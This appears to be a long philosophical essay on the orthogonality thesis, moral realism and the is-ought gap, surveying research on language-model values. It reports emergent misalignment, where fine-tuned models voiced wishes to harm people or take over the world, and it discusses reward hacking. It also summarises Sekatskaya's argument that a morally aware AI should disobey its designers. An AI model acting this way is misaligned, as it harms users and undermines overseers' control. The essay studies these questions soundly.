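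Müller and Cannon consider repairing the argument for risk by adding the premise that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that this premise would need a substantial defence, and that such a machine might have no motivation at all, in which case it might not be dangerous. But the Go machine lacks only *moral* motivation and is as motivated as ever to win.

They also suggest that defenders of the orthogonality thesis could say that no goal is better than any other. In that case, people who call human extinction a "risk" would be expressing only their own ethics and could not discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism himself, yet argues about ethics almost every day, and he cites Simon Blackburn, an expressivist who is as certain as any realist that people mustn't stomp on babies.

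Part of the dispute may come from the word "intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a thick concept, so calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. That would explain why many people hesitate to call a machine intelligent if it kills everybody to win a board game.

### Railton's shared root

Peter Railton is a realist who rejects internalism, so he can't argue that moral truths move everyone who learns them. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he instead explores the idea that there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If there is, engineers could not leave the ethical part out of an intelligent machine, or remove it later, without seriously damaging the rest.

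Railton's main evidence is about children. The people who look after a baby are the most important part of her world, so she has to learn to predict them. She comes to understand that other people's desires differ from hers, and later that they can have false beliefs. To predict them well, she has to represent their minds as they are rather than as copies of her own. Railton compares this to how foraging animals build maps that don't depend on where they are standing. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, even though the adult has authority over them.

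Railton also discusses psychopaths, who are a less obvious counterexample than the brilliant, ruthless ones in films suggest. In the research he cites, they have trouble paying attention and controlling their impulses, and they fail to foresee bad consequences for themselves as well as for others. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans.

"Machiavellian" people, who manipulate others for their own ends, are a more serious difficulty, because they can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. Railton answers that taking advantage of a community is different from building one that is good at gaining knowledge. In trust-game experiments, Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the selfish strategy that economists call rational. No known human community consists mostly of people who play that way, and the communities that work together best depart from it furthest.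 He adds that a fleet of self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if the cars shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

Dung accepts that such a connection would go against the spirit of the orthogonality thesis, though not its letter. A superintelligence without moral abilities would still be possible, but engineers would be unlikely to build one. He answers Railton, too, by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation. But this doesn't fully answer him, because the connection Railton proposes covers a capacity both to detect what matters ethically and to respond to it appropriately.

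Railton's evidence better supports the part about detection. Any good planner needs to know what other people want. Railton thinks that a machine could use this knowledge ethically without having feelings, as long as it gave other people's goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. But a machine can predict what people want without giving their goals that weight. The evidence about communities also comes from people, who need one another's help and can refuse to give it. Ten thousand copies of one program could share everything they learned with each other and give no weight to anyone else's goals. Railton gives us some reason to expect that machines which learn among people will pick up habits of cooperation, but less reason to expect that they would keep those habits when cooperation no longer serves their goals.

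Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the right goal if the three premises about moral truth are true. If Railton is even partly right, there might instead be a limited number of resting places, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have to find out which starting points lead to the good ones.

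### Natural alignment

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) defends a more hopeful view of moral truth. She thinks people will not be able to control superintelligent machines for long, so she looks for ways a machine might come to share our values without anyone forcing it to. She calls this natural alignment. One version openly assumes that there are objective moral truths. She again compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an alien and a machine that all prove the same theorem correctly will agree. She says this gives only "a decent chance" of agreement about morality, because we don't know what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them.

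Later, though, she concludes that if an AI is a genuine agent and there is objective moral truth, its values will differ from ours only where ours are mistaken. This doesn't follow, even on her own view. She insists that moral laws are unlike physical laws because a free agent can recognise an obligation and break it. An AI with this freedom could know the moral truth and ignore it. The comparison with mathematics might explain why humans and machines would believe the same things about morality, but not why they would act on them.

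Sekatskaya accepts that her view implies a machine would have a duty to disobey its designers if it discovered that their values conflicted with the moral truth. In particular, she expects the machine to reject any set of values that treats it as a mere tool. Designers who hoped that moral truth would keep their machines safe would therefore have to accept that the machines might overrule them.

Another version of natural alignment doesn't need moral realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to move through water, and Sekatskaya suggests that intelligent social beings might develop similar norms because they all have to cooperate. A group whose members freely killed one another would not last long. This works only while cooperation benefits everyone involved, and a machine that could rewrite its own program might delete its concern for people once it no longer needed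 them.

Sekatskaya answers this worry with an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies. Nobody who cares about babies would take it, even for a reward. Like Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill, this explains why a machine that already cared about people might choose to go on caring, but it gives an indifferent machine no reason to start. A paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill that made it love babies, for much the same reason we would refuse the Psychopathy Pill.

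### Would the moral truth spare people?

Suppose Häggström's three premises are true, and a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. Whether people would survive then depends on what the moral truth is. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the only thing that matters is the total amount of pleasure, a perfectly moral machine would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very far from that arrangement, so the machine would take them apart along with everything else.

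Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though it might happen without harming anybody. They say it would then be odd to call extinction a risk. Dung says that if extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Bostrom proposed a compromise for the case where we could choose the machine's goal. The machine would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leave a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for people and other animals. That would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

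Häggström concludes that the possibility of self-motivating moral truths lowers the risk from AI without removing it. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at very roughly 10%. But his conclusion depends on what morality requires. Suppose that somebody builds a superintelligence, and let t be the probability that all three premises are true, r the risk of extinction if they are not, and h the risk of extinction if they are. The total risk is

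(1 − t) × r + t × h.

If t is 10%, r is 20% and h is 5%, the total is 18.5%, slightly less than the original 20%. If h is instead 40%, because we think it quite likely that a perfectly moral machine would have better uses for our atoms, the total rises to 22%.

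## Language models: where trained systems get their goals

A superintelligence that discovers the moral truth is still hypothetical, but researchers can already train language models in different ways and see what happens to their values. These experiments provide little evidence about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, but much better evidence about which goals to expect.

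A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely next time. The network learns grammar this way, along with facts about subjects such as chemistry. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

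Nobody enters a goal directly into a language model, so it isn't obvious what its goal would be. A user who asks for a sonnet gives it a task for a few seconds, and a model playing a pirate will talk as if it wanted treasure. Dung suggests that saying a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. On this view, a model that steered many different conversations towards the same result would have that result as a goal, whether or not it felt anything. Most experiments measure something weaker, a disposition to give one kind of answer or to choose one option over another.

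### Skill at getting any reward

Dung thinks reinforcement learning already displays something like the orthogonality thesis. Engineers choose a reward function, a rule for scoring what a system does, and the system learns to score highly. The rule can be almost anything, even something silly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same few targets, and it never finished the race. Becoming very good at getting points did not lead it to pursue finishing the race. Dung concludes that, at least in systems like this, how well a system pursues a goal is independent of what the goal is.

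Dung acknowledges that a system can't learn from a reward it almost never receives. More importantly, nobody knows whether training on just any reward can produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If only some rewards can, a system's general ability indirectly limits which goals it could have. Dung also doubts that the argument covers systems trained only by prediction, since some philosophers deny that these have goals.

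The reward function may not be the AI's goal, since very different goals could have earned the barn-painting AI the same reward. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has also learned a great deal from human writing, possibly including values.

### Values absorbed from text

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models for exactly this reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

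1. No agent can examine every possible course of action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess.
2. So an intelligent agent needs values to pick out the few possibilities worth considering. Evolution gave animals such values. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.
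3. Language models absorb their values from human writing, along with their knowledge. The continuations they find plausible are mostly ones that people would find both true and acceptable.
4. So the intelligence of a language model does not come apart from human values.

If a language model were asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, Heylighen expects it would suggest wire and machinery. He puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero.

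The first step is right, but the second shows only that an agent needs *some* way of ignoring most possibilities. The best chess programs also face too many possible games to examine, yet they play far better than any human. They have learned which positions are promising, where "promising" means only "likely to lead to a win". A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn which steps tend to lead to paperclips. Heylighen would answer that the world is much less orderly than a chessboard, and that nobody could list all the obstacles to making paperclips, which range from termites to meteorites. But generals have won wars without listing all the obstacles to winning. The maximizer needs only a better plan than its opponents have, not the best possible one.

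The third step is more plausible, and it is a good reason not to expect a text predictor to turn into a paperclip maximizer by itself. However, people also write thrillers, and a network that can predict the next line of a thriller must be able to continue the murderer's speeches as well as the detective's. Heylighen himself says that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. If they acquired their preferences from one kind of training, another kind might replace them.

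### What happened after training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered by accident how easily this can happen. In work released in 2025 and published in a later version in 2026, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said it wanted to hurt people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

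The model usually didn't behave like this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. So the effect depended on giving flawed code to someone who wanted working code, not on the flaws alone.

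Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question showed no such change. The researchers also got the effect from reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. Since a score carries far less information than a written example, they inferred that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some internal representation of it.

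It is unclear how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. The misalignment appeared late in training, and stopping before then still preserved an average of 93% of what the models would have learned about writing insecure code. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in all four models it covers, at rates between 17% and 35%, after training on other harmful datasets. The training examples evidently matter as well as the size of the model.

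These experiments are a problem for the view that a model's skills and values are separate parts that engineers can adjust one at a time, because training meant to change how a model wrote code also changed how it talked about human beings. They are at least as much of a problem for Heylighen. If learning from human writing tied intelligence firmly to decent values, a few thousand examples should not have been enough to weaken the connection while leaving the models able to program and hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code. Skill and decency are therefore connected, but further training can break and restore the connection, and the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a connection of this kind.

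### Predicting how bad behaviour spreads

The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment is that predicting human writing teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that training on bad answers makes it play a bad one. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with a pattern extracted from a model before anyone made it misaligned.

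In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that talk of personas is misleading. Before any harmful training, they measured how closely each of 822 prompts resembled the training examples in its effect on a model's internal activity. The closer the resemblance, the more evil the model's answer to that prompt tended to be after training. The average correlation between dissimilarity and evil was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models that were told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the form of the examples, by rewriting bad advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

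The two explanations may be more compatible than Li and colleagues suggest, since training could teach a model to adopt a bad character mainly in situations like those it was trained on. Under either explanation, a researcher with access to a model's internal activity and its training examples can predict fairly well where it will misbehave. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that we have no reason to expect one goal over another. The method would have been little help to a developer in 2024, though, because nobody had yet thought to make such forecasts.

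Even the reward does not determine what character a model ends up with. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through a trick that its designers didn't intend. Only models that learned to do this became more misaligned in general. But when the training prompts presented the trick as acceptable behaviour, models that learned it were about as well behaved as those that hadn't. Two models can therefore earn the same reward with the same trick and still differ in character, which counts against Dung's practice of inferring a system's goal from its reward function.

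*Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, by a blogger who writes as apxhard, draws a much bigger conclusion. The essay argues that if "is" and "ought" were independent, changing a model's values in one area should not change them in others, so "Hume cannot explain these results." But Hume's paragraph is about what we can deduce from what, and it doesn't imply that a mind will learn each thing separately. Someone who learns the words and tune of a song together may be unable to remember either without the other, but still can't deduce the tune from the words. Besides, bad behaviour spread from one area to another in these experiments, and nobody derived a value from a fact.

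### Asking models to choose

Emergent misalignment shows how training can disturb a model's values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the values of ordinary models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

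They then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such numbers predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

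The numbers fitted the choices of more capable models better. These models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all triplets, but the largest models' choices were circular in fewer than 1%. Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

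The exchange rates are the least reliable part of the study. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the categories stayed much the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A ratio like GPT-4o's may therefore describe only how a model weighs lives when it answers a bare question.

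Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence differently. Anyone who would rather have a week's holiday than a new bicycle should normally also prefer a *better* holiday to the bicycle. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the models passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, even though they nearly always recognised the better version when they saw two side by side. Nor did the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family do best:

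| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed after reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a useful check on the claim that coherence comes with capability, but one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, while a model that ignores the improvements and chooses every version equally often passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also unusually flat results, so high scores may partly reflect indifference to the improvements.

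A more serious question is whether the preferences affect how the models act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that seven models made consistent choices, and could predict about 94% of the choices they had held back. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, because judges preferred the version written with a prompt that stressed the importance of performing well 76.8% of the time. Whatever the rankings represent, they didn't work as incentives here, whereas a paperclip maximizer would write better if winning led to more paperclips.

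The best evidence that models have preferences comes from making them act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between tasks and then made them start the ones they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. As in Mazeika's study, more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. These preferences are too stable to be just noise, but they look more like an employee's likes and dislikes than a final goal that organises everything the system does.

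### Do more capable models come to want the same things?

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suggested this was because developers train their models on much the same text. Later studies support this convergence, with qualifications. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues compared how models ranked different kinds of question and found a typical correlation of about 0.79 between any two models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for work tasks from different industries, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed.

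*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international study of what people think is important. Advanced models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, and most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers attribute this mainly to the later stages of training, in which companies shape their models into stable and controllable tools, whereas Mazeika's team had pointed to the training text. Both could contribute, and neither study varied them separately.

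Models don't agree completely even when they can choose their own instructions. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) covers 54 runs in which models repeatedly rewrote the prompts that guided them. Three values appeared in every model, but two others appeared in only some. Grok and two GPT models adopted safety as a value, while Claude models treated it as an operating rule.

Training makes the values of language models fairly predictable. A person who has never used a company's new model can guess that it will be polite, prefer explaining a concept to recommending a product, and dislike obscene questions. She can guess this because she knows how companies train models, not because she knows the model is intelligent. If a company trained an equally capable model on very different material and rewarded very different behaviour, she should expect to guess wrong.

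The convergence is weak evidence that the models are discovering what is really good. Some moral realists do predict that intelligent minds will come to agree about right and wrong, and apxhard takes the friendliness of chatbots as evidence that "there's a right way to act". But language models have learned from overlapping collections of text, and their developers reward similar manners. In the same way, if twenty newspapers print the same news agency report, a reader doesn't have twenty independent reasons to believe it. Models also agree about things that nobody would call moral discoveries. In the experiments by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, for example, they tended to rank real estate work at the bottom.

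A realist could reply that human writing contains a good deal of moral knowledge, and that models learn it just as they learn chemistry. That may be true, but when a model outputs that water is H2O, it adds no evidence to what chemists had already found. If a model has learned from us that cruelty is wrong, its output likewise adds nothing to whatever reasons we already had for thinking so.

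## Learning values from human choices

When people rate a language model's answers during training, they often compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Some critics cite the is-ought gap as an objection to training machines on these choices. They argue that a record of what people choose is only a set of facts, and that no one can derive what a machine ought to do from facts alone.

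### Two meanings of "values"

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, point out that "human values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. We learn about preferences and principles in different ways. A camera in a car park can record how often drivers take spaces reserved for disabled people, but the recordings can't show whether drivers should take them.

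Researchers often don't distinguish values from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences in place of values. The first figure is rough, because the annotators disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a paper defined values. In one of the more careful papers, the researchers admitted that they had aligned the language model GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

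An earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), gives a simple example of the mistake:

- Few people tell the truth.
- So not telling the truth is ethical.

A designer who has a machine copy people may be tacitly assuming that what people do is what the machine ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and when some of them sent racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind. If anyone made this mistake, it was Tay's designers, by assuming that whatever Twitter users wrote was fit to copy, since Tay itself didn't infer that anyone ought to be racist.

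A designer can make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues answer that people don't even want all the values they observe in one another, because they know they will observe bad behaviour as well as good. This is a strong objection. They add a weaker one in the later paper, that the original problem returns "at a deeper level" because we can ask what facts justify the new premise. We can ask the same about any normative premise, including theirs. The new premise is a problem because it is probably false, not because facts don't entail it.

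Voting has a similar problem. The Moral Machine website asked people what a self-driving car should do in various moral dilemmas, and some researchers used the answers to build a system that picks the option with the most points. Kim and colleagues say this assumes that the option with the most points is right. As a counterexample, they cite the 77 to 45 vote at Pennsylvania's 1838 constitutional convention to deny Black men the vote.

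### Testing a plan against the facts

Kim and colleagues propose a division of labour in which ethical principles say what has to be true for an action to be right, and data help to establish whether it is true. One of their principles, which comes from Kant, is that a person's reasons for acting must be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting in the same way. They apply it to stealing a watch:

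1. The thief's plan is "If I want something on display in a shop and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it."
2. According to the principle, the plan is ethical only if he can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could steal and he could still get away with it.
3. Researchers could ask shop owners what they would do if theft were that common. Presumably they would install better security.
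4. He would then not get away with it, so the plan is unethical.

In symbols, let C(a) mean that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) that a performs the action. The plan passes only if

◇<sub>a</sub> P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒<sub>x</sub> A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

where ◇<sub>a</sub> means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and C(x) ⇒<sub>x</sub> A(x) means that x treats the reasons as justifying the action.

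The same test applies to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren whenever doing so would save time. If every ambulance did this on every trip, drivers might start ignoring sirens. A survey could help establish whether they would, but it would use people's opinions to predict what would happen, not to decide what is right.

This respects the is-ought gap, but the principle itself is open to doubt. A woman who shops early on Sunday because the supermarket is empty then would also fail the test, since the supermarket would not be empty if everyone with that reason came. Kim and colleagues say they only want to show how principles and data could work together, not to defend their principles fully. Whether their principle is right is a moral question, and they argue that no amount of data about shoppers could answer it.

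### One choice and three norms

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends the argument to nearly every current alignment method. Raters' rankings are descriptive, because they record which answer somebody picked. A written instruction such as "be honest" is normative, but a model trained to follow it learns from examples of which answers count as complying, and these are descriptive too. Spizzirri concludes that both kinds of signal leave open which norms they are supposed to convey. A rater's choice might express a deep moral commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence how the AI will behave later.

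Suppose a woman tells a medical chatbot that her father has advanced cancer and asks about his chances. One possible answer immediately gives the survival rate for all patients, which is very low. The other explains how doctors treat the disease and offers to go into the figures if she would like them. A rater picks the second. Her choice fits at least three norms, but they give different advice in two further cases:

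| Norm | The recorded choice | The daughter insists on hearing the figure | She insists, and the figure comes from patients very like her father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare people distress | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Let people decide what to hear | Hold back | Give the figure | Give the figure |
| Avoid figures that may not apply | Hold back | Hold back | Give the figure |

If the rater holds back in the second case but not in the third, only the last of these norms fits. More data can also expose whims and misunderstandings, which are unlikely to produce a consistent pattern. So Spizzirri goes too far in claiming that no further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity.

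Some motives are harder to tell apart. The rater might value letting patients decide for its own sake, or only because it leads to fewer complaints. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows, with a simple example, that a system which even slightly confuses people's means with their ends can learn a badly wrong goal. A rater who always holds back might also prefer candour but consistently fail to choose it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that favouring the simplest explanation of behaviour isn't enough to rule out such interpretations, however absurd they seem. People can rule them out because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rationally they behave. The paper calls these "normative assumptions", but they help answer the factual question of what the rater wants.

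Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and established that raters consistently try to spare people distress, they would not know whether the raters are right to do so or are condescending to people who are entitled to the truth. Both possibilities fit the same choices, so observing more choices could not show which is true. Asking the raters whether they are right would only reveal more about what they think. The is-ought gap supports this part of Spizzirri's argument.

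Written principles also leave a lot of room for interpretation. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that condense many recorded choices into a short list of principles. It compared two ways of applying the same list, one using a language model as a judge and the other a majority vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

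### Supplying the premise openly

A designer can reply by stating the missing premise. She might say that a medical chatbot ought to tell people whatever they would want to know after thinking it over, and use data only to find out what that is. Spizzirri considers a more general version of this reply, based on assistance games. In an assistance game, the machine is built on the assumption that the person it helps has a utility function, and it learns about this function from that person's behavior. Spizzirri answers that this "merely relocates" the gap, because the assumption is a normative commitment.

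That would be a good objection to a designer who claimed to have derived everything from data. But any argument for a substantive "ought" needs a normative premise somewhere, so stating it where others can criticise it is an improvement. Spizzirri's other objection is more damaging. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and if he was right, no utility function can fully represent what people value. A machine could score each value separately, but it would still have to choose one action. This is a reason to think the designer's premise is false, but it doesn't depend on the is-ought gap.

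Designers sometimes deny that they need a normative premise. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a system that learned to give moral verdicts from a large collection of people's judgments. Its developers called their approach descriptive because it concerned facts such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", not the claim that abandoning babies is bad. A response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects that a system which gives moral verdicts can't avoid being normative. Delphi's verdicts could serve as evidence of public opinion, as a poll does. But a hospital that let Delphi decide which patients to treat first would be assuming that it ought to follow public opinion.

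### Good behaviour without a derivation

Another reply is that a machine can behave well without anyone deriving an "ought". A trainer teaches a guide dog to stop at kerbs without proving to it that it ought to. Training causes behaviour, so it can work without a valid argument for that behaviour.

Spizzirri accepts that current methods make systems more helpful and honest under conditions like those of their training, but expects these improvements to break down as systems become more capable and meet unfamiliar situations. A lookup table that gives "2" for "1+1" matches a calculator only on the sums it contains. But whether a trained system is more like the table or the calculator is a factual question, and Spizzirri calls the expected breakdown an empirical prediction.

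Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks philosophy matters most to alignment in unfamiliar situations. People use philosophy to decide how their concepts apply to new cases, and AI systems will often have to do the same. They will need both the ability and the disposition to do this in ways that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability and worries more about the disposition. The is-ought gap doesn't rule out producing both through training.

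Training still doesn't justify the developer's choice of what to train for. A company could probably train a medical chatbot to be candid or to be protective, and success with either wouldn't show that it had made the right choice. Spizzirri's alternative, a system that never stops revising its values and the concepts behind them through contact with people, has the same limitation. Continued learning might help the system cope with new problems, but what people tell it is still a fact about people. Spizzirri admits that this doesn't close the is-ought gap and thinks that nothing can.

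### Thick models of value

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, either as evidence of what people value or as a standard for AI. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing them with "thick models of value", a name that alludes to thick concepts such as "cruel". They say preferences mix values with everything else that affects choices. For example, a man who puts his career before his relationships makes the same choices whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. They also consider written principles too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told to "be helpful" might provide them, refuse, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to the student.

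A thick model adds rules about what can count as a value or norm. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds:

- **Subject:** a value might have to be part of living well, which excludes mere means such as acquiring wealth.
- **Practice:** a norm might have to be one that a community really accepts.
- **Fitness:** a value might have to prove beneficial from many points of view, or a norm might have to be one that people can justify to each other.
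- **Improvement:** a new value might have to correct an error or omission in an old one.

They compare such rules to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says.

Their main example is an earlier project in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants at first cited the Bible and wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether following one value rather than another would make someone wiser, and the researchers combined these judgments to identify the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

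An interview like this could reveal which of the three norms the rater in the cancer example had in mind, so it is more informative than a bare choice. But what people attend to, and what they judge wiser, are still facts about them. To conclude that ChatGPT ought to follow the winning values, we need the premise that it ought to follow what people judge wise after reflection. This is far more plausible than the premise that it ought to copy whatever they do, but somebody has still chosen it. Edelman and colleagues are fairly open about this. They say that a model of value has to "take a stance" on what values are.

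The comparison with grammar makes the stance look more neutral than it is. An ideally coherent Caligula wants other people's suffering for its own sake, so a rule that excluded only things wanted as a means to something else would allow his value. Requiring people to be able to justify their norms to one another would exclude a norm that permitted torture, but that requirement is already a moral one, and Caligula wouldn't accept it. There is also little evidence yet of how well such models work in practice. Edelman and colleagues describe them as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

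### Different conclusions from the same gap

Miles used the is-ought gap to argue that intelligence can't supply a final goal, and added that final goals can't be stupid. Kim and colleagues used the same gap to argue that developers need independently defensible principles, which makes sense only if some principles are easier to defend than others. The gap doesn't establish that, since an error theorist could agree that data can't justify a machine's goal and add that nothing else can either.

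But the gap doesn't count against the assumption, and it doesn't support the idea that every goal is equally justified. An accountant can't deduce from a company's payroll records what it ought to have paid its staff, but some wages could still have been fairer than others.
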